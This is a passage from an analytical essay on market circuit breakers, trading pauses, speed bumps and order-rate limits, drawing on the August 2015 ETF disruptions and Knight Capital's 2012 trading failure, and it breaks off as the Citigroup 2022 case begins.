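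Jian and colleagues avoided this selection bias by using every minute before the first halt, including those when the index moved away from the trigger. Clapham's sample contains only approaches that ended in an interruption, which should, if anything, have made trading appear to accelerate. Trading in that sample slowed instead, which is fairly strong evidence against a rush in those markets.

Researchers need to compare two markets that have fallen equally far for the same reason, when only one of them is close to a halt. Some have tried to make this comparison with mathematical models. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 2019 model by Lera, Sornette and Ulmann that estimates how prices would have moved without a circuit breaker. It produced a magnet effect for every realistic combination of settings, but this result depends on the model's assumptions about how those prices would have moved.

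Chen and Gao compared the same shares before and after the exchange placed them under "special treatment", which narrowed their daily price limit from 10 to 5 per cent. Exchanges give that status to companies in trouble, so the companies' circumstances changed along with the limit.

Limit Up-Limit Down offers a better opportunity. The price bands for large US companies' shares double in width at 3:35 p.m., 25 minutes before the market closes. A share trading 4.5 per cent below its reference price is half a percentage point from the edge just before that time and 5.5 points from it just after. It has fallen just as far in both cases. Trading always changes near the close, so researchers could use smaller companies' shares, whose bands stay the same, to remove that effect:

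effect of being near the edge = (selling before 3:35 − selling after, large companies) − (selling before 3:35 − selling after, smaller companies)

A positive result would mean traders sell faster because a pause is close. Traders know the bands will widen at 3:35 and might hold back in the last few minutes before then, so the "before" period should end slightly earlier.

An exchange could run an even clearer test by assigning triggers to shares at random. It might announce that it will pause some shares after a fall of 5 per cent and otherwise similar shares after 7. If traders sold more heavily after a 4.5 per cent fall when the trigger was 5 than when it was 7, the nearby halt would be the cause. A third group with a secret 5 per cent trigger would show whether traders were reacting to the rule itself or to something else about the fall.

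## What happens when only part of a market is halted

Most throttles stop one security, one program or one exchange while everything connected to it keeps running. A partial halt might push selling into whatever is still open. As Moser warned, it can also take away prices and hedges that other traders rely on, which does harm even if no selling moves. This happened in US markets on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, mostly within an hour.

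### The morning of 24 August 2015

Shanghai's main share index had fallen 8.5 per cent overnight, and investors flooded US exchanges with orders to sell at any price. SEC staff published a research note that December reconstructing what followed, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its main findings. SPY, in the table below, is the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500.

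| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:25 | S&P 500 futures, down 5 per cent, pause until 9:30 |
| 9:30 | Share trading opens, with SPY down 5.2 per cent |
| 9:35 | SPY has fallen as much as 7.8 per cent; the New York Stock Exchange has opened 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies |
| 9:40 | SPY is back above its opening price |
| 9:45 | Price bands narrow by half and 50 pauses begin; the exchange has opened 86 per cent of its S&P 500 companies |

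The openings were late partly because people were taking care over them. On the New York Stock Exchange, a designated market maker can open a share by hand when buy and sell orders are badly unbalanced. The exchange's own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), reports 2,647 manual openings that morning. The market makers committed more than six times their usual capital to steady prices. But while they worked, traders elsewhere had no opening price from the main exchange for many of the country's largest companies.

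To save time, the exchange had suspended its requirements to publish likely opening prices and get an official's approval for large changes. BlackRock, an asset manager that runs many exchange-traded funds, argued in a paper republished by Hedge Fund Alpha that this left other traders with even less information.

The delay also kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The official S&P 500 index used each share's last price on its main exchange, so a company that had not opened was counted at Friday's closing price. If half the index by value has fallen 8 per cent and the other half has not opened, the official fall is 4 per cent. That morning the official index fell by at most 5.2 per cent, less than the 7 per cent needed to trigger a 15-minute halt, while live prices from all exchanges implied a fall of about 8 per cent.

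Individual securities paused instead, 1,278 times compared with 39 on a typical day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) cites SEC figures showing that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds, while 80 per cent of such products never paused. On NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these products, 79 paused at least five times each, for a total of 552 pauses.

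Fund prices also fell further than share prices. Wilson and colleagues found that almost 20 per cent of exchange-traded products dropped by more than a fifth, compared with 4.5 per cent of shares on the New York Stock Exchange and 6.9 per cent of those on Nasdaq. A fund usually holds some shares that have fallen less than the worst ones, so many funds must have been trading well below the value of their holdings.

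### How traders keep a fund's price in line

An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and investors trade shares in the fund itself. Suppose the basket is worth $100 per fund share, but heavy selling has pushed the fund down to $99. A trader buys the fund at $99 and at the same time sells the basket short, borrowing the underlying shares and selling them for $100. Certain large firms can exchange fund shares for the underlying shares with the fund's issuer. The trader uses those shares to repay the loan and keeps the $1 difference, less costs. This buying and selling pushes the two prices together until the gap is too small to be worth trading on.

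When some of the underlying shares stop trading, the trader no longer knows what the basket is worth. If three of a fund's ten equally weighted shares have stopped and each might reopen as much as 20 per cent lower, the basket could be worth up to 6 per cent less than at the last traded prices, so a trader who buys the fund at a 1 per cent discount could still lose money. The trader also can't sell the three shares to offset the risk of holding the fund. Index futures might serve as a substitute, but on 24 August they were at or near their own limits around the opening. Rules against short selling at falling prices had also come into force for more than 2,000 securities.

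If trading in the fund itself pauses, nobody can buy it, however cheap it is. A trader who has already sold the basket short and is waiting to buy the fund is left with a short position and nothing to offset it.

Traders also worried about cancelled trades, as they had in May 2010. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, a market maker buys 100 fund shares at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, making $10. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, and the fund has risen to $103, the market maker has to buy the shares again at that price and loses $690. Nobody knew at 9:35 that exchanges would cancel only about 20 trades that day.

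But missing share prices were only part of the explanation. QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares, traded far below its value until 9:37, even though all of those shares had opened on time. Wilson and colleagues also point out that funds of foreign shares routinely trade in good order without live prices for the shares they own. Traders in those funds are used to estimating values, whereas traders in funds of US shares generally relied on live prices, and many of their programs shut down when the prices stopped making sense.

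### Pauses that held prices down

The pauses slowed the recovery more than the fall. In *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, fund analyst Nadig (2015) highlights the SEC's finding that about 60 per cent of pauses came while prices were rising. According to Wilson and colleagues, 88 per cent of those pauses occurred after the bands narrowed at 9:45, so more than half of the day's pauses interrupted a rise after that time.

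Until 9:45, a heavily traded fund could fall 10 per cent before reaching the edge of its band, but after 9:45 it could rise only 5 per cent before pausing. One market maker described this to the exchange's researchers as "elevator down" and "stairs up".

NYSE Arca's reopening auctions made the stairs steeper. A collar limited how far the auction price could be from a reference price, to guard against typing errors and brief shortages of orders. For securities above $50, the collar was just 1 per cent. Suppose a fund worth $96 pauses at $70, and buyers are ready to pay its full value. The auction can reopen it at no more than $70.70. Buyers immediately push it up 5 per cent to $74.24, where it pauses again:

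highest price at next pause = last price × 1.01 × 1.05

At that rate the fund has to pause five more times to get back to $96, which takes at least 25 minutes. An auction without a collar could have reached $96 at once. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC's staff concluded that the exchange's narrow limits restricted how quickly funds could rebound and may have caused further delays.

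### Which funds paused, and where the trouble spread

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC paper by Gerig and Murphy, compares the funds that paused with similar ones that did not. Pauses followed a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds were more likely to pause if they normally moved closely with the S&P 500, and less likely if their shares changed hands often relative to the number outstanding.

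Those results suggest that a fund's first pause usually happened because investors were selling the US market as a whole, and funds without many regular traders ran out of buyers. They do not show how much the pauses then added to the mispricing. The evidence that they added to it comes mainly from rising prices that repeatedly hit their bands.

In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), the consulting firm Cornerstone Research studied how trading pauses affected linked markets. Its sample was 462 funds with listed options. Trading paused in 90 of them, and in 50 of those it paused more than four times. Trading paused in only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds.

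When a fund pauses, trading in its options stops too. Options on funds that paused also went longer without firm bids and offers before trading stopped or after it resumed, so the disruption extended beyond the pause. In the first half-hour, spreads on the funds were on average seven times as wide as over the next five trading days, while spreads on options were only twice as wide. Option spreads did not increase with the number of times the underlying fund had paused.

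Two funds that track the S&P 500, SPY and Vanguard's VOO, stayed fairly close to the futures price, with spreads about six times their usual width. BlackRock's IVV owned the same shares, but trading in it was paused twice, and between the pauses its spread reached more than 250 times the average. While options on IVV were trading, their spreads were about as wide as those of options on the other two funds. Option traders coped better than traders of the fund itself, probably because they could use futures or the other funds to work out what IVV was worth. Cornerstone did not test this explanation, and its exploratory analysis did not control for other differences between the funds.

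### Single-stock halts in London

In a Bank of England working paper, *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) studied how 169 trading halts on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011 affected other securities. Most occurred when a share was about to trade at least 10 per cent away from its last auction price. Trading in that share then stopped for about five minutes and resumed with an auction.

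The researchers compared these halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest to it in date and time of day. For the 15 minutes after each halt or near-halt, they measured trading in all the other shares in their sample of 615.

Looking at the other shares avoids a bias in comparing halted shares with shares that nearly halted. A share counts as nearly halted only if its price then stays inside the limit, so these shares will look calmer than halted ones even if halts have no effect. Brugler and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary limit of 7 per cent. Shares that crossed it were more volatile afterwards than shares that almost crossed it, although neither group had been halted. Any of this bias that remains in the other shares should make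 halts look more disruptive than they are.

The other shares were slightly calmer after a halt. Their realised variance, a measure of volatility, was about 7 per cent lower than after a near-halt, and their spreads were about 1 per cent narrower. Trading volume did not rise, so there was no sign that investors sold other shares because they could not sell the halted one.

The estimated reduction in volatility is about 0.14 standard deviations. Brugler and colleagues report about half a standard deviation, but they divided an effect measured in logarithms by a standard deviation that was not. The effect is only just statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 per cent. Volatility was already about 3 per cent lower in the 15 minutes before the halts than before the near-halts. That gap could be chance, but if it isn't,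 the halts account for perhaps 4 percentage points of the reduction.

The study therefore gives stronger evidence that isolated halts did little harm to other shares than that they helped them much. Brugler and colleagues warn that the result might not hold in a crisis affecting the whole market, and cite August 2015 as a possible exception. They also report that Cui and Gozluklu (2016), who studied 54 US pauses, found large price movements and higher volume in other shares. Those pauses followed unusual trading in particular companies, so a market-wide crisis cannot explain why the results differ.

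### Rules introduced after 2015

Exchanges and regulators changed several of the rules that had caused trouble.

| Problem in August 2015 | Later rule |
|---|---|
| If a security had no opening trade, its first band depended on opening quotes, which could be far from its value | The band starts from the previous day's close |
| Other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not | Everyone waits for the listing exchange to reopen the security |
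| Some trading resumed a few milliseconds before the new bands arrived | Trading cannot resume without bands |
| Bands were twice as wide until 9:45 and then narrowed at once | Bands are no longer doubled in the morning |

FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses* describes the first of these changes, made in 2016. Wilson and colleagues expected the change to eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of spurious pauses. The gap before new bands arrived had lasted only milliseconds, but 4,059 trades took place outside the bands on 24 August, and some securities fell sharply during the gap and paused again.

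The SEC (2017) approved a rule that keeps a security paused until its listing exchange reopens it, even if that takes more than ten minutes. One trader had told the New York Stock Exchange that the market needed "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt". The rule comes close to that, and it concentrates orders in one auction. Another change the SEC approved that April requires publication of the auction's reference price, its collars and how many times the exchange has extended it. Greenwald and Stein's theory supports this kind of pause because buyers learn something before they commit themselves.

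The evidence since then is encouraging but thin. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), there were 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 a day, and only 11 per cent of limit states led to a pause. The daily figure is slightly higher than the 39 on a typical day in 2015, but the number of securities has grown from about 7,600 to 10,800. Funds priced at $3 or more together averaged fewer than two pauses a day. The committee that runs the plan saw no need to adjust the bands.

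Ordinary days don't show whether the new rules would prevent hundreds of repeated pauses. March 2020 was a harder test of the market-wide halts. In 2015, late openings had kept the index above the level that triggers such a halt. They did not do so in March 2020, when three of the month's four market-wide halts began within six minutes of the opening. But those halts also stopped trading in individual securities, so it is difficult to tell how well the new reopening auctions would have worked on their own.

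### Supervising hundreds of pauses at once

When hundreds of securities pause, a queue builds up for the people who have to deal with them. The number of pauses in force at any moment is:

pauses in force = pauses starting per minute × minutes each one lasts

If 1,000 of the pauses on 24 August had been spread evenly over the first hour, about 17 would have begun every minute and 83 would have been in force at a time. A market maker active in a tenth of the affected securities would have had 100 restarts to handle. At two minutes each, they would have taken 200 minutes of work in that hour, enough to fully occupy more than three people. The pauses actually came in bursts, such as the 50 at 9:45.

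BlackRock reported that market makers had to switch their automated pricing back on by hand after pauses, and that many firms did not have enough staff. Some firms had also reached their automatic risk limits and could not place more orders until someone overrode the limits. As in May 2010, each safeguard made sense for the firm that used it, but because they all required a person at the same time, the supply of buyers depended on how fast a few employees could work. Paul Schatz, an investment manager who recognised the falling fund prices as a flash crash, told InvestmentNews that prices had rebounded before he could finish typing his orders.

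The New York Stock Exchange responded by proposing to let designated market makers open more shares electronically on volatile days. Under the new thresholds, they would have had to open only 573 securities by hand on 24 August instead of 2,647. This would leave people more time for the most difficult cases, but a machine might open a share that somebody should have examined.

Coordination between exchanges can prevent one from resuming trading while another is still looking for a price. It can also give everyone the same price bands and reopening rules, and make clear which trades will stand. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, had suggested that inconsistent reopening procedures may have added to the volatility. With a common procedure, a supervisor also has fewer explanations to check when a security fails to reopen.

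A pause cannot create willing buyers, and someone must still decide how much of the market should stop together. Wilson and colleagues considered pausing a fund whenever enough of the shares it held had paused, but the exchange rejected the idea. Funds of foreign shares trade well while those shares' home markets are closed, and a fund's price can help traders value shares that have stopped trading. Halting everything linked to IVV would have stopped trading in SPY and the futures, whose prices were the best guides to IVV's value.

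A market-wide halt would have replaced hundreds of staggered pauses with one, and the exchange thought a trigger based on the number of securities already paused was worth studying. Luparello, the SEC's director of trading and markets, was glad that no market-wide halt had occurred. In InvestmentNews' *BlackRock proposes shutting stock market down when volatility spikes*, he said he did not think people had needed a pause to become more certain about the data.

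Longer reopening auctions involve a similar trade-off. They give people more time and make another pause in the same share less likely. But as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, they can prolong the mispricing of funds that own the share, because traders in those funds have to wait longer for its price.

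## Whether small delays and order-rate limits help anyone supervise

A trading halt lasts long enough for a person to act, even if many do not. Most delays that exchanges impose on ordinary days are far shorter. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light, which is about 700 times as long as the 350-microsecond delay at IEX.

| Throttle | Length | Quarter-second reactions that fit into it |
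|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | 350 microseconds | 0.0014 |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | 1 to 3 milliseconds | 0.004 to 0.012 |
| Eurex, Germany | 1 or 3 milliseconds | 0.004 or 0.012 |
| Taiwan's batch auctions until 2020 | 5 seconds | 20 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | Usually 1 to 9 seconds | 4 to 36 |

### What a speed bump protects

A speed bump gives a market maker time to withdraw an outdated price before a faster trader can take it. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $50.00 when the price jumps to $50.05 on another exchange. A fast trader's order to buy arrives after 190 microseconds and the market maker's cancellation after 200, so the trader gets the shares five cents too cheaply and the market maker loses $50. If the exchange delays the buy order by 350 microseconds but not the cancellation, the order arrives after 540 microseconds, when the offer is already gone.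 Delaying both messages equally would not help, because the order would still arrive first.

Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, argue for delaying every message except cancellations. IEX delays traders' cancellations too, but its own updates to waiting orders skip the delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, therefore describe IEX's speed bump as asymmetric in practice, although people often call it symmetric.

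In each design, software withdraws or changes the price. US regulators also ruled out any delay long enough for a person to step in. When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it accepted only a "de minimis" delay, meaning one too short to impair access to the exchange's prices, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*. The SEC had proposed a ceiling of one millisecond. The Trade's *Eurex begins test run of speed bumps in derivatives market* quotes Thomas Book, then chief executive of Eurex, as saying that Eurex's speed bump was "not about slowing down trading" but about fairness.

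### IEX's alphabetical start

IEX began exchange trading in stages, in alphabetical order of ticker symbol. Alphabetical order has little to do with how shares trade, so the shares that had not yet switched were a good comparison group. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018), an SEC study, found that trading costs fell on average, and fell most for shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. Spreads narrowed by 1.8 to 2.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about 3 per cent. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders (adverse selection). The effect on price discovery was mixed.

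The delay may not explain all of the improvement. IEX had used it since 2013, when it was still a private trading venue. Becoming an exchange gave IEX's quotes legal protection, so other traders could no longer bypass them for a worse price elsewhere. Hu suggests that some of the improvement came from a lower risk of one large order sweeping through several exchanges at once.

*Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition* (Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain, 2018) reports that after the speed bump, traders reacted more slowly to events in the order book and there were fewer flickering quotes, which appear and vanish almost at once. At this timescale, the reactions come from programs. Steadier quotes might make a screen easier for a person to follow, but the study measured market quality, not how well people watching the market understood it.

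### Two verdicts on one Canadian exchange

TSX Alpha reopened on 21 September 2015 with a speed bump that delayed most incoming orders by a random one to three milliseconds. Market makers could post and cancel waiting orders without delay if the orders were large enough. Their programs could therefore detect an investor's trades on other exchanges and withdraw quotes on Alpha before the rest of that investor's order arrived.

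*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that after the change, about two thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha's best prices disappeared without trading once orders began to arrive on any exchange, compared with 15 per cent before. An investor who saw 1,000 shares on Alpha and tried to buy there and elsewhere at once could expect to get about 330 of them, instead of 850.

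Fast market makers on Alpha gained because they avoided large orders that tend to move the price and kept the small, safer ones. Other exchanges received more of the risky orders, and spreads across the Canadian market widened by around 0.2 cents. The widening was confined to shares in which trades often use up everything on offer at the best price, where spreads grew by 0.3 to 0.45 cents.

Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), from the Bank of Canada and the investment industry's self-regulator, reached a milder conclusion in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*. They compared 240 Canadian shares with 207 similar US ones between July and December 2015, leaving out the four weeks around the change, and found no rise in trading costs across the market. Effective spreads, which measure what investors actually pay, may have fallen by 0.6 basis points, from an average of about 13.5. In an earlier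 draft, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016) had estimated that quoted spreads rose by 0.66 basis points. The two estimates point in opposite directions, but each is only roughly a twentieth of the spread.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Chen, Foley and colleagues used a public feed that omits some trading venues and doesn't identify traders, so they had to infer who was trading from the orders. For example, they treated an order sent to several exchanges at once as a sign of a large institution. Anderson and colleagues had the regulator's complete records, with a code for each trading desk. Those records showed that institutions that used Alpha heavily had begun to send fewer orders to several exchanges at once. In the public data, such an institution would have started to look like a small investor. This helps explain why the teams disagree about which traders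 moved to Alpha. It explains less of their disagreement about spreads, where the missing venues may matter more.

Neither team could fully separate the effect of the delay from other changes that took effect the same day. Alpha began to pay traders who accepted waiting orders and charge those who posted them, its prices lost their legal protection, and its owner closed a sister exchange. To account for the fees, Chen, Foley and colleagues compared Alpha with CX2, an exchange with the same kind of fees but no delay. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha than on CX2, while slower ones did worse. This is the best evidence that the delay itself mattered and that it favoured the fastest programs. The delay also made the displayed quantities less reliable for a person trying to buy from a screen.

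### Eurex and its undelayed rival

Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, introduced a simpler speed bump on 3 June 2019. According to Eurex's *Passive liquidity protection*, the speed bump delayed orders that would trade immediately by one millisecond in options on German shares and three milliseconds in options on French shares. Euronext, Eurex's main rival in the French options, imposed no delay.

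Le Moign's *Securing Passive Liquidity* (2024) compared the same kinds of French options on the two exchanges for two months before and after the change. Quoted spreads on Eurex narrowed by 0.016 relative to Euronext, about a tenth of the average spread of 0.16. The paper's text gives a fall of 15.9 per cent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Trading volume fell by about 5 per cent. *Effect of Speed Bumps* (2021), by the French markets regulator AMF, also found narrower spreads but no significant change in volume.

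Le Moign then studied Euronext, using a matched sample and a longer period, and found that liquidity improved there as well. For options traded on both exchanges, spreads fell by 8.5 per cent on Eurex and 7.2 per cent on Euronext. Fast traders seem to have moved to Euronext, since trades within ten microseconds of one another rose from 26 to 35 per cent of volume there and fell from 17 to 16 per cent on Eurex. Their arrival may have increased competition.

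But something unrelated to the delay could also have caused an improvement on both exchanges. Options that traded only on Eurex help test this, because they had the delay but no competing exchange. Le Moign found fewer fast traders in those options but no significant improvement in liquidity, whereas the AMF found narrower quoted spreads. The evidence that the speed bump helped Eurex is therefore good but not conclusive.

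### Paying for speed in the laboratory

If a delay made speed less valuable, firms might spend less on it and trading might slow to a more manageable pace. Firms rarely reveal what they spend, so *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) tested the idea on 56 students in Toronto. In each round, groups of three or four students competed for an outdated quote worth 100 coins. Beforehand, they could spend some or all of a small allowance on speed. A simulated market maker tried to cancel the quote first, taking five seconds on average. Speed bumps lasted between half a second and 7.5 seconds.

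When a fixed delay applied only to the students, the chance that the quote was still there when the delay ended was:

chance = e^(−delay in seconds / 5)

That is 82 per cent after one second, 55 per cent after three and 37 per cent after five. A longer delay therefore reduced the value of winning the race. When the same delay also applied to the market maker, it postponed the whole race without changing anyone's chances.

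The students behaved much as this predicts. They spent 75 per cent of their allowance on speed when there was no speed bump, about 60 per cent when only they faced one, and 71 to 75 per cent when the market maker faced it too. Spending never came close to zero, because the students were also racing one another. The result on real exchanges could be less encouraging. *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) presents a model in which fast traders can demand more speed as delays get longer.

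Although the laboratory delays lasted seconds, nobody could use them to intervene, because the students made their only decision before each race and software handled everything after that.

### Delays long enough for a person

Betfair lets people bet against one another while a match is being played. A customer who offers odds on a football team will usually regret the offer if the team scores before someone accepts it. Betfair therefore holds new bets during play before matching them. The delay is typically one to nine seconds and sometimes as long as 12, according to Bet Angel's *Why is there a delay when placing bets?*, a help page from a betting software company. Betfair says the delay is meant to let customers cancel unmatched bets when conditions change.

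Even seconds can be too few. *Already Scored*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, reports that official data from American football games reach paying customers three to four seconds ahead of the video. Against a rival who bets the moment the data arrive, a viewer has:

time to cancel = delay − video lag

With a lag of 3.5 seconds, a five-second delay leaves the viewer 1.5 seconds to cancel, and a one-second delay leaves no time.

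Brown and Yang (2015) found in *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* that when Betfair lengthened its delays, spreads narrowed, more money was available at the best odds, and customers placed more orders and traded more. A delay of several seconds can evidently benefit a market, at least when many participants are watching the same event.

Of these devices, Betfair's delay comes closest to human oversight, because it gives a person time to notice a goal, decide what it means and cancel a bet. However, these customers are supervising their own offers. They also have almost nothing to work out, because a goal is much easier to interpret than a malfunctioning program. Programs can also cancel bets during the delay, and the results on spreads and volume do not show how much of the improvement came from people.

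Longer delays may also slow the spread of information. Bizzozero, Flepp and Franck (2018), in *The effect of fast trading on price discovery and efficiency*, studied people who bet from inside tennis stadiums and could act before television viewers saw each point. Their bets made the odds adjust more quickly. A delay that protects television viewers from these bettors could leave the odds out of date for longer.

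### The case for batch auctions

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim think that exchanges should stop processing orders one at a time. In their account, market makers lose money on outdated quotes even when everyone receives the news at the same instant. Suppose ten equally fast firms see a price change. One is the market maker, trying to cancel its quote, and the other nine are trying to take it. The exchange must put one message first, and nine times out of ten it will be a message from one of the nine:

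chance of losing the quote = (*N* − 1) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of firms. Buying faster equipment does not solve the problem, because the other firms can buy it too.

If the exchange instead matches orders in batches, the market maker can cancel at any time before the next auction. A faster rival has an advantage only when news arrives so close to the auction that only the rival can respond in time. For a firm that is 100 microseconds faster, in a market with an auction every 100 milliseconds, this happens with one piece of news in a thousand. If several fast firms still try to buy at the old price, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards its new value and reduces the market maker's loss.

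Khapko and Zoican cite a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas that supports the proposal. The study found better liquidity with frequent batch auctions than with continuous trading. Trading firms have objected that investors in such auctions cannot be sure of their price. Johannah Ladd, who spoke for a European association of these firms, also told Markets Media that market makers would have to wait for the next auction to hedge.

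None of this depends on people having time to think. Budish, Cramton and Shim subtitled their 2014 paper on implementing the idea "Slowing Down Markets to the Blink of an Eye".

Taiwan's stock exchange used a much longer interval, matching orders every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. A trader could have read the result of one auction and changed an order before the next. But five seconds is not long enough to find out why a price has moved, and there were more than 3,000 auctions a day in each share.

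The switch could in principle show what a market loses when it gives up intervals long enough for a person to react. But the pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide that month, so a simple comparison of spreads before and after would mix the two effects. Spreads would in any case measure only the effect on trading costs. To learn about supervision, researchers would need to know whether brokers caught fewer mistaken orders once they lost the five seconds.

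### Limits on the number of orders

An order-rate limit seems more useful than a speed bump to a supervisor trying to keep up, because it reduces the number of orders. It would mostly affect high-frequency traders. Anderson and colleagues found that these traders sent 92 per cent of all orders in Canada and made 42 per cent of trades. They sent about 77 orders for every trade, compared with five for institutions and two for small investors.

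Recent rules in China and India use order-rate thresholds mainly to decide which traders need closer attention. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, China's stock exchanges treat an account as high-frequency if it submits or cancels at least 300 orders in a second or 20,000 in a day. The account's owner must give the exchange additional information and may have to pay higher fees. India's 2025 rules for small investors' algorithms require anyone whose program exceeds ten orders a second to register it with the exchange.

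No single person could review orders at either rate. If each order took ten seconds to review, checking a program running at India's threshold would take 100 people, and checking one at China's would take 3,000. Registration could help supervision more than the threshold itself does, because an official who sees strange orders can find out which program sent them and whom to call.

There is much less evidence on the effects of order limits than on those of speed bumps. *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, a review for the British government, considered a cap on the number of orders per trade and a rule that orders must stay in the order book for a minimum time. The necessary data analysis did not exist, so the review's conclusions rest on reasoning from first principles, which it calls "an unfortunate handicap".

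A strict cap on messages would leave more of a market maker's prices out of date, because most of its messages update old prices. A minimum resting time has the opposite effect to a speed bump, since it stops a market maker from withdrawing a price that has just become wrong. In both cases the market maker would probably widen its spreads. Some exchanges have looked for more selective methods. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe fees that apply only to fast traders who take quotes during bursts of intense activity. They also report that Aquis, a European exchange, banned trading firms from taking quotes for their own account in 2016. Spreads there fell by 11 per cent, and the quantity on offer at the best prices doubled.

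### Who gained, and what nobody measured

The most consistent benefit of a speed bump is a narrower spread on the exchange that uses it. Market makers lose less to faster rivals, and investors who trade there pay a little less. Aramian and Comerton-Forde consider the effect on whole markets unsettled, partly because IEX handles only about 2 per cent of US trading and Alpha changed so much at once. On Alpha, the gains went mainly to the fastest market makers, possibly at other traders' expense.

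None of these studies measured supervision. They recorded spreads, volumes, the speed of programs' reactions and spending on technology, but not whether anyone found a fault sooner, corrected an order or stopped a program. There would have been little point in looking, because a person can't act within a delay of a few milliseconds. Betfair's delays vary, and some are long enough for a person to act, so its records could show whether more customers cancelled bets by hand after a goal under an eight-second delay than under a five-second one. That comparison would test only whether people can withdraw an offer they already understand.

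## Whether people can stop a runaway system in time

When a single firm's program goes wrong, the firm's own staff are usually best placed to stop it. Official accounts of failures at Knight Capital in 2012, Everbright Securities in 2013 and Citigroup in 2022 include enough timings to show how the time was spent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders (parent orders) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until each parent order was complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, an old function in SMARS that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to track when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested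 whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required a check.

On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer detected when a parent order was complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

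Staff could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight could not match to customers' orders. They could not quickly tell where the position came from because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also lagged when volume was high, and some of its figures that morning were wrong.

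Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. After that, flagged orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update, but it made things worse here because staff did not know that one server had missed the update. If they had switched SMARS off first, the mistaken repair would have lost no money until they switched it on again.

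### What a one-minute limit might have saved

Knight's average rate of loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

If losses built up evenly, an automatic limit that stopped SMARS after one minute would have kept the total loss to about $10 million and saved about $450 million. Stopping SMARS after five minutes would have saved about $410 million.

The first minute may well have cost Knight less than the average minute. Knight lost money partly because it had to get rid of enormous positions, and a small position is usually cheaper per share to unwind. The mistaken repair probably also made the later minutes worse. But prices are often unsettled just after the market opens, which could have made the first minute unusually expensive.

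A limit on the position could have stopped the orders even faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. A limit that tight might also have stopped SMARS on ordinary days, but the positions would have passed even a $200 million limit in about 80 seconds.

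### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as part of a hedge for a client's trade. The main accounts of what followed are the *Final Notices* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

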